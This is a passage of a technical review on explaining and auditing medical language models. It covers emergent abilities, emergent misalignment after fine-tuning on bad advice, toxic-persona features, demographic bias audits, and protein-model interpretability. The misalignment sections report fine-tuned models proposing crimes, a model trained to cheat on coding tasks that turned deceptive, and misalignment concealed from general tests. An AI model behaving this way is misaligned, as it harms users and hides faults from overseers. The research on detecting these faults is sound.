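Investigators must know that an error exists before they can locate it inside a model. Emergent behaviour, which nobody designed or predicted, makes errors harder to notice. Researchers use "emergent" in two different senses.

Emergent behaviour can mean an ability that small models lack and larger ones have, often appearing abruptly as models grow. This is a problem for explanation because much of the detailed work on internals uses small models, and its findings may not hold for the larger ones that clinicians consult. The term can also mean a broad change in behaviour after training on a narrow task. Such a change is hard to find because nobody knows which behaviours to check. A team that trained a model on health advice would test its health advice, but would have little reason to ask it how to get money quickly.

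Predicting a behaviour doesn't explain it either. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models' average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as they grow. Developers can extend that curve to estimate a larger model's average error, but they still can't say why a model recommended one drug over another.

### Steady progress and sudden scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if only larger models have it. Typically, models score no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, then do much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

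Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps could be a mirage. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they argued that harsh metrics make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model has to work out a drug dose in ten steps, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. If the model gets credit only when all ten steps are right, its chance of getting credit is p¹⁰.

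| Chance that each step succeeds (p) | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% |

If each row represented a larger model, the smallest models would seem unable to do the task at all. On a test of 100 such questions, the model with p = 0.6 would more likely than not score zero. If the test gave credit for each correct step, the same models would improve steadily with size. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that the curve looks even more like a jump when researchers test only a few model sizes.

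Multiple-choice accuracy can also hide progress. If the probability of the right option rises from 20% to 24% to 28% while a wrong option stays at 27%, the model's answer changes only at the last step.

The harsh metric may still be the right one for a hospital, since a calculation with nine correct steps and one wrong one can produce a dangerous dose. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that someone who had measured p in the smaller models could have predicted the improvement, but they did not object to using such metrics.

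*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes this. It reports that some abilities appear only once a model's training loss (its error in predicting text) falls below a threshold, even on continuous metrics, and it proposes defining emergence by loss instead of size. It also warns that a continuous metric can improve without the model getting better at the task. For example, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that ignores the question and always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5, while one that ignores the question and always gives every option 25% averages 0.75.

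The choice of metric probably explains many of the published jumps in ability, but not all of them, and the dispute is still open. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. For instance, models that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one with an ability and one without it. The average over many training runs then rises gradually even though individual runs differ sharply.

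Scores can rise steadily with model size even if the way models reach their answers changes, so a smooth curve does not show that an explanation of a small model also applies to a larger one. In the triage experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, lettered options lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B but raised that of Gemma 3 12B. An explanation that attributed the smaller model's mistakes to the layout of the options would not have applied to the larger model, which is from the same family and three times the size.

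### Bad health advice and requests for money

Betley and colleagues discovered the other kind of emergence in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on code with security holes. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave them 44 test prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal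 or unethical acts, but not if it was merely wrong.

Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced misalignment, while training on the correct answers didn't. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because reviewers are less likely to notice it. With health advice, misalignment appeared even when only 25% of the training answers were subtly wrong.

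Ten of the 44 prompts concerned health, so the test partly overlapped with the medical training data. But bad advice in the other fields caused a similar amount of misalignment, so the overlap can't fully explain the result.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on four open-weight models. It used 5,400 medical examples and sampled 30 answers to each of eight general questions.

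| Model | Misaligned answers after harmful medical advice | Misaligned answers after good medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 0.0% |

Eight questions are a small sample, but *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that a medically fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time on 168 prompts from outside medicine. The rate depends heavily on the model and the data. An Olmo model trained on another set of bad medical advice gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time.

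### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They ran the test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one. Ten of these features had the strongest effect on misalignment.

The team named the most powerful feature "toxic persona" because the passages that activate it most are mainly quotes from morally questionable characters. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The rise in this feature's activation also separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from all the aligned ones.

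Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Strengthening the direction for such a character makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that direction. The same direction also promotes other bad behaviour, which would explain why the effect is so broad. This explanation would also fit how easily the effect reverses. Misalignment from insecure code almost disappeared after training on 120 examples of secure code, and training on correct health advice for the same number of steps left misalignment at 0.5%.

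Vetter and colleagues found similar features in the open models. One of them responds to requests to make a chatbot "evil" or "uncensored". Steering Gemma 3 27B with this feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, far more than fine-tuning had. In the other three models, steering with random features almost never had this effect. This is better causal evidence than most of the medical steering studies offer.

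However, the features whose activity rose most were not the ones that worked best for steering. The features that most strongly caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also did not consistently remove it. A feature that can produce a behaviour is therefore not always the one that produced it in the fine-tuned model.

Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led it to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors. A hospital that monitored only this feature could therefore miss a model that had become less accurate without producing more malicious output.

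### What the features leave open

The features don't explain why some training data have this effect and other data don't. *Position* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on odd but harmless preferences also caused misalignment. The rate was 5.9% of coherent answers for unusual aesthetic tastes and 4.5% for scatological ones. Those data contain no bad advice of the kind a villainous character would give. Examples within a single harmful dataset also differ greatly in their influence. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that training on one selection of 5% of the data gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size gave only 20%.

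Who wrote the text also seems to matter. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same content did. This suggests hospitals should worry more about model-written training examples than about mistakes in their own notes, though neither team tested clinical notes.

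Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They measured how far 822 chatbot prompts that allow a harmful answer lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was to those data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Presenting the same content as programming tasks instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment.

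For comparison, the original models were told to act evil. Harmfulness then had almost no consistent relationship with distance (an average of −0.08), which is good evidence that fine-tuning does something different from assigning a villain's role. This doesn't rule out persona features, because they could be more active on prompts that resemble the training data. The correlation in the fine-tuned models may also partly reflect how much freedom a prompt allows, since open-ended prompts were closer to the medical, financial and sports data.

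Distance helps to predict where a known problem will be worst, but not what the problem will be. Someone first had to ask the right questions to discover that bad medical advice leads to suggestions of crime, which a developer could not have predicted from the distance measurement.

### Do general models hallucinate less because of emergence?

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) compared seven general-purpose models with four medical ones in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. The median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The researchers argue that safety emerges from broad training on large amounts of text rather than from narrow medical training.

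The tests came from the Med-HALT benchmark. Some require a model to reject a wrong answer presented as correct, or to recognise that a question is nonsense. Others require it to give the title of a research article from its web link, which mostly tests memory. The first version of the study counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, so the results partly measure ordinary accuracy.

The two groups also differ in much more than medical training. The medical models in the first version, PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlphaCare-13B, were all small and built on early LLaMA models. They were compared with much newer systems such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0. The revised version added MedGemma, but one newer medical model can't make the groups comparable.

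*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found a similar gap but warns that this doesn't show medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the models differed in generation and scale of training. MedGemma-27B, a more recent medical model, often came second in that benchmark. Medical training may still weaken models in other ways. *MedVH*, a benchmark for models that read images, found that medical models hallucinated more than general ones despite doing better on standard medical tasks. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* compared MedGemma with general Gemma 3 models of the same size and found only minor losses on general benchmarks. That comparison is fairer, but those benchmarks don't measure medical hallucination.

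The 25-point gap is therefore not evidence of emergence. Researchers would need to run the same test on one model before and after medical training to show that the training causes hallucinations, and on several sizes of one model family to show that resistance to hallucination emerges with scale. Strong general models also still hallucinate. In *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, hallucinated in 29.1% of cases, and every model fell for traps such as non-existent guidelines. Models newer than those tested may do better.

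### Explanations after an update

If developers fine-tune a medical model on new guidelines or replace it, an explanation of the old version is only a hypothesis about the new one.

Some tools still work after a model is lightly updated. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o, before its training as an assistant, and the autoencoder still identified useful features after further fine-tuning. They caution that this fine-tuning was brief and that longer training might require new tools. An autoencoder trained before an update also has no feature for a concept that the model learned only during the update.

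Li and colleagues show that an explanation can transfer badly from one model to another. They fine-tuned two identical copies of an Olmo model, one on bad medical advice and the other on insecure code, then extracted a "misalignment direction" from each. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%.

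An old feature can still be useful as a warning. When only 5% of the health advice in the training data was wrong, GPT-4o scored 0% on the misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature had already become more active. The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive on others. However, it stayed mostly inactive in models that gave some garbled and harmful answers after training on human-written text. Increased activity is therefore a good reason to investigate, but an update can be unsafe without it.

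Ordinary tests can miss problems too. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later training on harmless data hid misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original bad data. If a vendor accidentally trains a model on faulty health advice and then corrects it with good advice, the hospital should retest the model with questions like those in the faulty data, because it may behave well on everything else.

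## Auditing for bias and shortcuts

An audit tests for a fault that the auditor has named beforehand, such as worse advice for women or a risk score that depends on the layout of a note. An auditor may show that a model refers fewer women than men with the same symptoms and still not know why. Finding a direction for "female" inside the model doesn't show that any woman gets worse advice.

### Changing the patient and nothing else

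In a counterfactual patient test, the auditor writes several versions of a case that differ in only one attribute, such as race, sex or income, and compares the model's advice. The clinical facts stay the same, so the attribute must have caused any systematic difference. Hint tests apply the same logic by planting an answer in the prompt. Auditors can also vary the wording. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a set of 415 cases that includes changes in identity and language.

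Suppose an auditor has 100 cases of abdominal pain in 30-year-olds, each written once about a man and once about a woman, and asks a language model whether each patient needs urgent hospital care.

| | Woman: urgent | Woman: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Man: urgent | 50 | 14 |
| Man: not urgent | 6 | 30 |

The model refers 64 of the men and 56 of the women, a difference of 8 percentage points. Its advice changes with the patient's sex in 20 cases. But models often answer with some randomness, so the auditor also runs the men's version twice and finds that the advice changes in 12 cases even though the prompts are identical. Those 12 changes are the noise floor, so most of the 20 could be noise too.

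Random changes should go in both directions equally often, so the evidence of bias is the imbalance of 14 against 6. If sex had no effect, an imbalance at least this large would still occur about 12% of the time. A hundred cases are therefore too few to settle the question, but the same imbalance in a thousand cases, 140 against 60, would be strong evidence. The noise floor also varies widely between models. *Instability Floors* (2026) reports rates from 2.5% to 23.7% across five models acting as clinical agents, so a 10% rate of changed answers could indicate a problem in one model but be only noise in another.

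### Differences that are medically right

Suppose the auditor also finds that the model recommends a pregnancy test for 97 of the women and none of the men. This much larger difference is correct, because a pregnancy outside the womb can cause such pain and can kill. Clinicians therefore have to decide before the audit which differences they expect for each kind of advice.

*Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Rao, Boutrous et al., 2026) defines bias as systematic differences in performance or outputs across subgroups. Taken literally, that would include recommending pregnancy tests for women but not men. The same mistake can occur in automatic scoring. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost marks for bias because it mentioned a patient's African descent when diagnosing a kidney disease, although the reasoning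 was clinically appropriate.

### Omar's 1.7 million answers

The best-known audit of this kind is Omar, Soffer and colleagues' *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (*Nature Medicine*, April 2025). The team gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions, one without a label and 31 with different social or demographic labels. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers about triage, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

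Nine language models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for cases labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they recommended mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. The patterns appeared in every model and held after correction for multiple testing.

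With this many answers, even tiny differences become statistically significant, so the size of each effect matters more than its p-value. A sixfold ratio could mean a rise from 1% to 6% or from 10% to 60%, which would affect very different numbers of patients. Omar and colleagues found no support for the differences in clinical reasoning or guidelines. That is convincing for sexuality and imaging, but less so for housing, since a patient with nowhere to recover may need to be admitted.

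### No detectable racial bias in pain scores

In a newer audit with a quite different result, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 24 configurations in November 2026. They used six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. Each patient had one of four races and one of two sexes, either stated outright or suggested only by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

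This is good evidence that any effect on pain scores is small, because 237 of the 238 differences on the clinician's cases were reliably within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because differences of about 20 percentage points remained possible in the first part of the study.

The study also shows how an audit can produce a false alarm. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's when names were the only cue. The average gap was 0.133 points when the White man was named Greg Baker and 0.010 when he was named Todd Walsh. If the team had used only one name per group, it could have mistaken the model's response to "Greg Baker" for an effect of race and sex.

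Audits can also give false reassurance. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that rating as their score every time. Those scores could not have shown any bias, so the team removed the rating from the cases.

The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration, although the clinician's reference answer was always the low dose.

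These results don't refute Omar and colleagues, who tested other models, other decisions, and other labels, such as housing and sexuality. Results also vary with the prompt. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases. It reports ten significant demographic differences in accuracy with a basic prompt and none when the models wrote out their reasoning. Black patients accounted for four of the ten instances of lower accuracy. An even split among four groups would give 2.5, so this is weak evidence that they fared worst.

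### The same headache in two ZIP codes

Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same case, a two-week headache with blurred vision and nausea, and varied only the ZIP code. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 75.1% of patients from low-income areas to the emergency room, compared with 63.7% of those from high-income areas. The low-income area had the higher rate in all six pairs of ZIP codes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no gap, and GPT-5.4-mini showed a small, inconsistent one. None of Gemini's 2,100 responses mentioned income or location, so reading its stated reasons would not have revealed the problem.

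The difference is hard to defend, mainly because these symptoms need urgent evaluation in anyone. Even if poverty justified sending more poor patients to hospital, it could not justify sending too few rich ones. A doctor might still argue that an uninsured patient may be unable to get a specialist appointment, while an American emergency department has to treat everyone. Wong takes this argument seriously but replies that a ZIP code describes a neighbourhood rather than a patient, and that nobody can correct an assumption missing from the model's output.

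The finding is based on a single case, and ZIP codes also correlate with race and population density. Among the high-income areas alone, Gemini's referral rate ranged from 58% to 72%, a wider spread than the average gap between high-income and low-income areas.

Wong also stated the patient's circumstances explicitly, with 30 answers per condition. Gemini referred 23% of patients from a "nicer" ZIP code and 73% of those in public housing. Claude referred 63% of patients with private insurance and all uninsured patients. Wong reports that all three models referred poorer patients more often, but GPT's lowest rate, 87%, was for someone with two jobs and no insurance. An instruction to ignore occupation, insurance and address removed Claude's gap but only reduced Gemini's ZIP code gap from 11.4 to 5.8 points.

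### Finding gender and race inside a model

Researchers can look inside an open model for the source of such differences. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) had OLMo-7B write short case histories. The model made 98% of its sarcoidosis patients and 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients women, while women make up about 64% and 76% of US patients with these diseases.

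The team took the activations for "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied them into one middle layer at the disease name. Doubling their strength made every patient male. Race was harder to change. It depended on both early and middle layers, and altering several layers together worked only partly.

They then used the method to assign a gender or race to 1,000 real hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. Copying in activations for "female" instead of "male" raised the share of "yes" answers by 3.5 percentage points, and "Black" instead of "white" raised it by 8.25. When the prompt stated the attribute instead, the increases were 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race. The 8.25-point result varied by 5.8 points either way across four wordings of the question, and the copied activations were twice their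 normal strength, so the larger effect for race may not reflect a bias that explicit labels conceal.

### Where switching off race stopped working

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, searched two Gemma 2 models for sparse autoencoder features that predict a patient's race from a discharge summary. The most predictive feature activated on "African American", but also on cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. An auditor who examined only the models' outputs might not have thought to test for those associations.

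Strengthening this feature raised the share of patients whom the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening the corresponding feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race. Ahsan and Wallace describe strengthening the feature as changing only the patient's race, which is doubtful because the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and may add the idea of violence directly.

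They next tried to reduce bias by switching the feature off. When the models invented a patient with a given condition, this worked better than an instruction to avoid stereotypes:

| Share of invented patients who were Black | Before | With the instruction | With the feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B model) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (2B model) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
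| Uterine fibroids (9B model) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The more realistic tests used hospital notes and pain cases in versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. The models had to say whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should receive pain medication. Race changed the log-odds of "yes" by 0.15 to 0.20 in four of the five tests, enough to move a 50% probability to about 54% or 55%. In the fifth test, on fibroids, the change was 0.51, which would move it to 62%. The smaller model was more willing to give pain medication to Black patients, so the effect didn't always go against them.

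Ahsan and Wallace switched off all the race features they had found, seven in one model and nine in the other, but this changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests and overcorrected in the other. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be spread across many clinical concepts in realistic notes. If so, removing it could also remove information the model needs.

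They also do not want a model to ignore race entirely. They reject demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive answers for each group, as a general goal in medicine because enforcing it can discard clinical information associated with race.

### CAST and the marks left by templates

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. For example, research databases such as MIMIC replace patients' names with placeholders. If notes about dying patients happen to contain more placeholders, a model can learn to predict death from the number of placeholders. It couldn't use this shortcut in a working hospital, where notes contain the real names.

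Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, introduced CAST, a method for finding such patterns and training a model without them. The task was to predict from a discharge note whether a patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two encoders, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, which accepts longer texts. A Gemini model then labelled each feature three times. CAST suppressed a feature only if Gemini labelled it all three times as a trace of formatting or de-identification with no relation to death. The suppressed features included those for line breaks, list markers, section markers and placeholders.

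During training, CAST subtracts these features from the activations at one layer, and the layers above learn to predict death from what remains. The AUROC figures below are for one type of autoencoder, TopK:

| Encoder and layer | MIMIC-IV, ordinary training | MIMIC-IV, artefacts deleted from the text | MIMIC-IV, CAST | MIMIC-III, ordinary training | MIMIC-III, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.826 | 0.842 |
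| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.803 | 0.828 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.853 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.843 |

All the models were trained on MIMIC-IV. On both MIMIC-IV and the older MIMIC-III notes, CAST raised AUROC in three of the four set-ups and lowered it slightly in the fourth. In the set-up where CAST helped most, deleting the artefacts from the text worked nearly as well, but deletion reduced performance in the other three.

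The MIMIC-III results don't show that CAST helps at a new hospital, because both collections come from the same hospital and the autoencoders were trained on notes from both. Mu and Chen acknowledge that this isn't a test of a shift in the data. CAST therefore remains untested on the problem that motivated it, which is that a model can fail when it is used elsewhere.

Suppressing an equal number of features related to death made predictions worse, so the choice of features matters. Suppressing random features would have been a fairer comparison, since removing medical evidence should worsen predictions anyway. No clinician checked the labels. Mu and Chen acknowledge that a formatting feature may carry valid information, which could happen if doctors add a certain section only for very sick patients.

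### Whether outputs are enough

Output tests cover only the inputs someone thinks to try, which is the argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals. An auditor who varies only the stated income in patient records could pass a model that ignores that figure but infers income from ZIP code. Deleting every mention of race from a note doesn't rule out racial bias, because the rest of the note can reveal the patient's race. Two models can also give identical answers throughout an audit even though only one relies on a template that the hospital is about to replace. Inspecting the internals might reveal that dependence before it causes errors.

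Output tests examine the advice patients receive rather than the model's internal activations. They work on closed models and can cover the whole product, including its prompt, settings and any documents it retrieves. Internal findings can also make a problem look worse than it is. In Gemma, a feature linked to race looked alarming, but switching it off barely changed the model's answers on realistic tasks.

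Neither output tests nor current internal methods can establish that a model is free of bias outside the cases tested. Internal methods are most useful for suggesting what to test, as with cocaine and incarceration. Only a test of the model's advice can then show whether the association affects patients. Independent auditors of a closed model can't inspect its internals, so they have to test a wider range of cues.

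### What auditors should record

Rao and colleagues know of no unified framework for auditing bias in medical language models, although their database search had produced 41,143 records by June 2026, before most of the screening. *Instability Floors* follows TRIPOD-LLM, which adapts a reporting checklist for medical prediction studies to language models. The checklist makes a study easier to assess, but a fully reported audit can still use only one name per group or too few cases.

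Young and Matthews recommend using several names per group, giving paired versions the same random seed, reporting the noise floor and testing each configuration that a hospital will use. They saved the exact request, full response and time of each call to an outside provider, in case the provider changed the model. They also counted invalid answers, because dropping them without reporting them could hide a bias if a model returned more of them for one group.

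The direction of each error also matters, because opposite errors can cancel out in an overall rate. If changing the patients' race made a model send ten sick children home and admit ten healthy ones, the overall admission rate would stay the same. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) separates undertriage from overtriage.

Rubrics measure the quality of the written answer. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) has raters score seven areas from 1 to 5: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnosis, the order of events, uncertainty, safety and communication. Raters flag safety-critical errors separately and record each underlying error once, listing every score it affects. If the scoring rules change after someone has seen the results, the auditor keeps the old ratings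 and rescores every affected answer.

The separate safety flag matters because a good average can hide a dangerous omission. In their earlier review, Jiang and colleagues describe a test where models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the safety-critical ones. They recommend capping the total score when an answer fails on safety, so that good communication can't make up for a missed emergency. They also want agreement between raters corrected for chance, since two raters who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time.

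Nobody has yet tested whether different raters using the proposed rubric reach similar scores, and the scores describe only the text, not what caused the advice.

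## Protein, DNA and cell models: explanation as a research tool

If a model predicts death from the line breaks in a clinical note, a clinician can see at once that something is wrong. Biologists rarely have this advantage, because nobody can read a protein or DNA sequence the way a doctor reads a discharge summary. It is therefore hard to tell whether an unfamiliar pattern in a sequence model is a mistake or a real discovery.

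### Filling in missing amino acids

Most of this research uses ESM-2, a family of protein models trained only to predict hidden amino acids in a protein from the rest. The training data contain only sequences, with no information about a protein's shape or function.

A protein's shape and function affect which amino acids are likely at each position. A protein chain folds up, so positions far apart in the sequence can touch. Suppose position 12 has a negative charge and touches position 80, which has a positive one. A mutation that makes both positive would push them apart and could ruin the protein. The versions that survive evolution tend to keep both charges or swap both, so the amino acid at position 12 helps to predict the one at position 80. A model that uses this regularity has to encode a link between the two positions, which is information about the fold. Similarly, if an enzyme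 can't work without a histidine at one position, nearly every related enzyme will have a histidine there.

*Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* notes that how well ESM-2 fills gaps can indicate how good its structure predictions are. According to *From conservation scores to language models*, up to 63% of the strongest weights in some attention heads of protein models connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. That review adds that such a correlation doesn't prove the model relies on structure when making predictions.

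A protein language model has not necessarily learned physics. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, cite work suggesting that protein models store common sequence patterns and the contacts between them, and other work tracing their predictions to related proteins in the training data. Such a model could encode that positions 12 and 80 vary together in one protein family without representing charge.

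### Four levels of evidence

Once someone proposes a meaning for a feature in a sequence model, the evidence for it can come at four levels:

1. The feature matches known biology, for instance by firing where a database records a binding site.
2. It predicts data that nobody used to find or name it.
3. Altering it changes the model's output in the way its meaning implies.
4. A laboratory experiment confirms the biological claim.

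Altering a feature shows what the model uses, but finding out what a protein or cell does requires an experiment. A feature can have a large, specific effect inside a model and still be useless for predicting how real cells behave.

### How InterPLM matches features to annotations

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters and six layers. Each layer represents each amino acid as 320 numbers, which the autoencoders expanded to 10,240 features. They then compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated protein database.

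Ordinary scoring would miss many good matches. One feature fires on just two amino acids in the part of a protein that marks it as a tyrosine recombinase, an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA. It did so in all 45 such regions in the test data. But each region is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature covers only 1.1% of the annotated positions, and its F1 score would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted errors by amino acid and successes by region:

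precision = correctly marked amino acids / all amino acids on which the feature fires

recall = annotated regions in which the feature fires at least once / all annotated regions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With this rule, the recombinase feature scores 1.0. To count as a match, a feature needed an F1 above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on a second set of 25,000. Up to 2,548 features per layer passed, covering up to 143 concepts, compared with at most 46 of ESM-2's own neurons per layer, covering 15 concepts.

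Since the autoencoder has 32 times as many units, it is fairer to compare about 25% of its features with 14% of the neurons. The shuffled-weights control is better evidence. When the team scrambled ESM-2's weights and repeated the procedure, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds still detected single amino acids. The complex features must therefore come from what ESM-2 learned. A later version of *InterPLM* found substantially more concepts in a larger, 650-million-parameter ESM-2.

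A match can still mean less than its label suggests. A feature gets full credit for a region after firing on one amino acid in it, so it may give little information about where the region starts or ends. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, trained an autoencoder that favours features with similar activity at nearby positions, and compared its features with 270 experimentally verified short functional patterns, or motifs. The best feature for each motif had a median AUROC of 0.88, against 0.80 for a standard autoencoder. But one feature matched 17 different motifs, all at the very end of the protein chain, so a label based on only one of them would have been far too specific.

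The share of features that get a label is also a poor measure of what a model contains. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that folds proteins and reasons about their function, and that takes its input from another protein model, ESM-C. Labels fitted 21.3% of the features from ESM-C and 13.6% of those from RumiFold's internal folding memory. Yet the folding memory had dedicated features for 32 of 141 kinds of binding site, while ESM-C had them for 17. ESM-C's labelled features mostly detected protein families.

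In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 described all 16,384 features of one ESM-C autoencoder. Simon and Zou tested their own automatic descriptions by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet use them to predict feature activity on new proteins, much as O'Neill and colleagues tested medical descriptions. The median correlation was good, at 0.72, but Claude also received database information about each protein. A description may therefore score well by naming the right kind of protein without identifying the pattern in the sequence.

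### When a feature matches nothing

Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than a fifth of InterPLM's features across all layers. An unlabelled feature may be noise, or it may detect something that Swiss-Prot leaves out. To form a hypothesis about one, a researcher collects the proteins that activate it most, checks whether it activates at the same place in their folded structures, and then searches other databases and the literature. If the pattern is consistent and still has no explanation, the researcher can predict what should happen when the amino acids at that place are changed.

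One InterPLM feature activates on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif shared by a group of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in the remaining protein, so the feature revealed a label missing from Swiss-Prot. This is useful but isn't new biology, and reviewers of *InterPLM* pointed out that an ordinary search for similar sequences would probably have found it too. Another feature suggests where certain bacterial enzymes bind magnesium and a sugar compound, but Simon and Zou say this still needs validation.

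*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closer to producing a new hypothesis. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments. Some of the model's features associated with high melting temperatures activate on known stabilisers, such as the bonds between pairs of cysteines, while others activate on amino acids with no known stabilising role. A laboratory could replace one of these amino acids and measure whether the nanobody melts at a lower temperature.

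### Predictions about unrelated proteins and mutations

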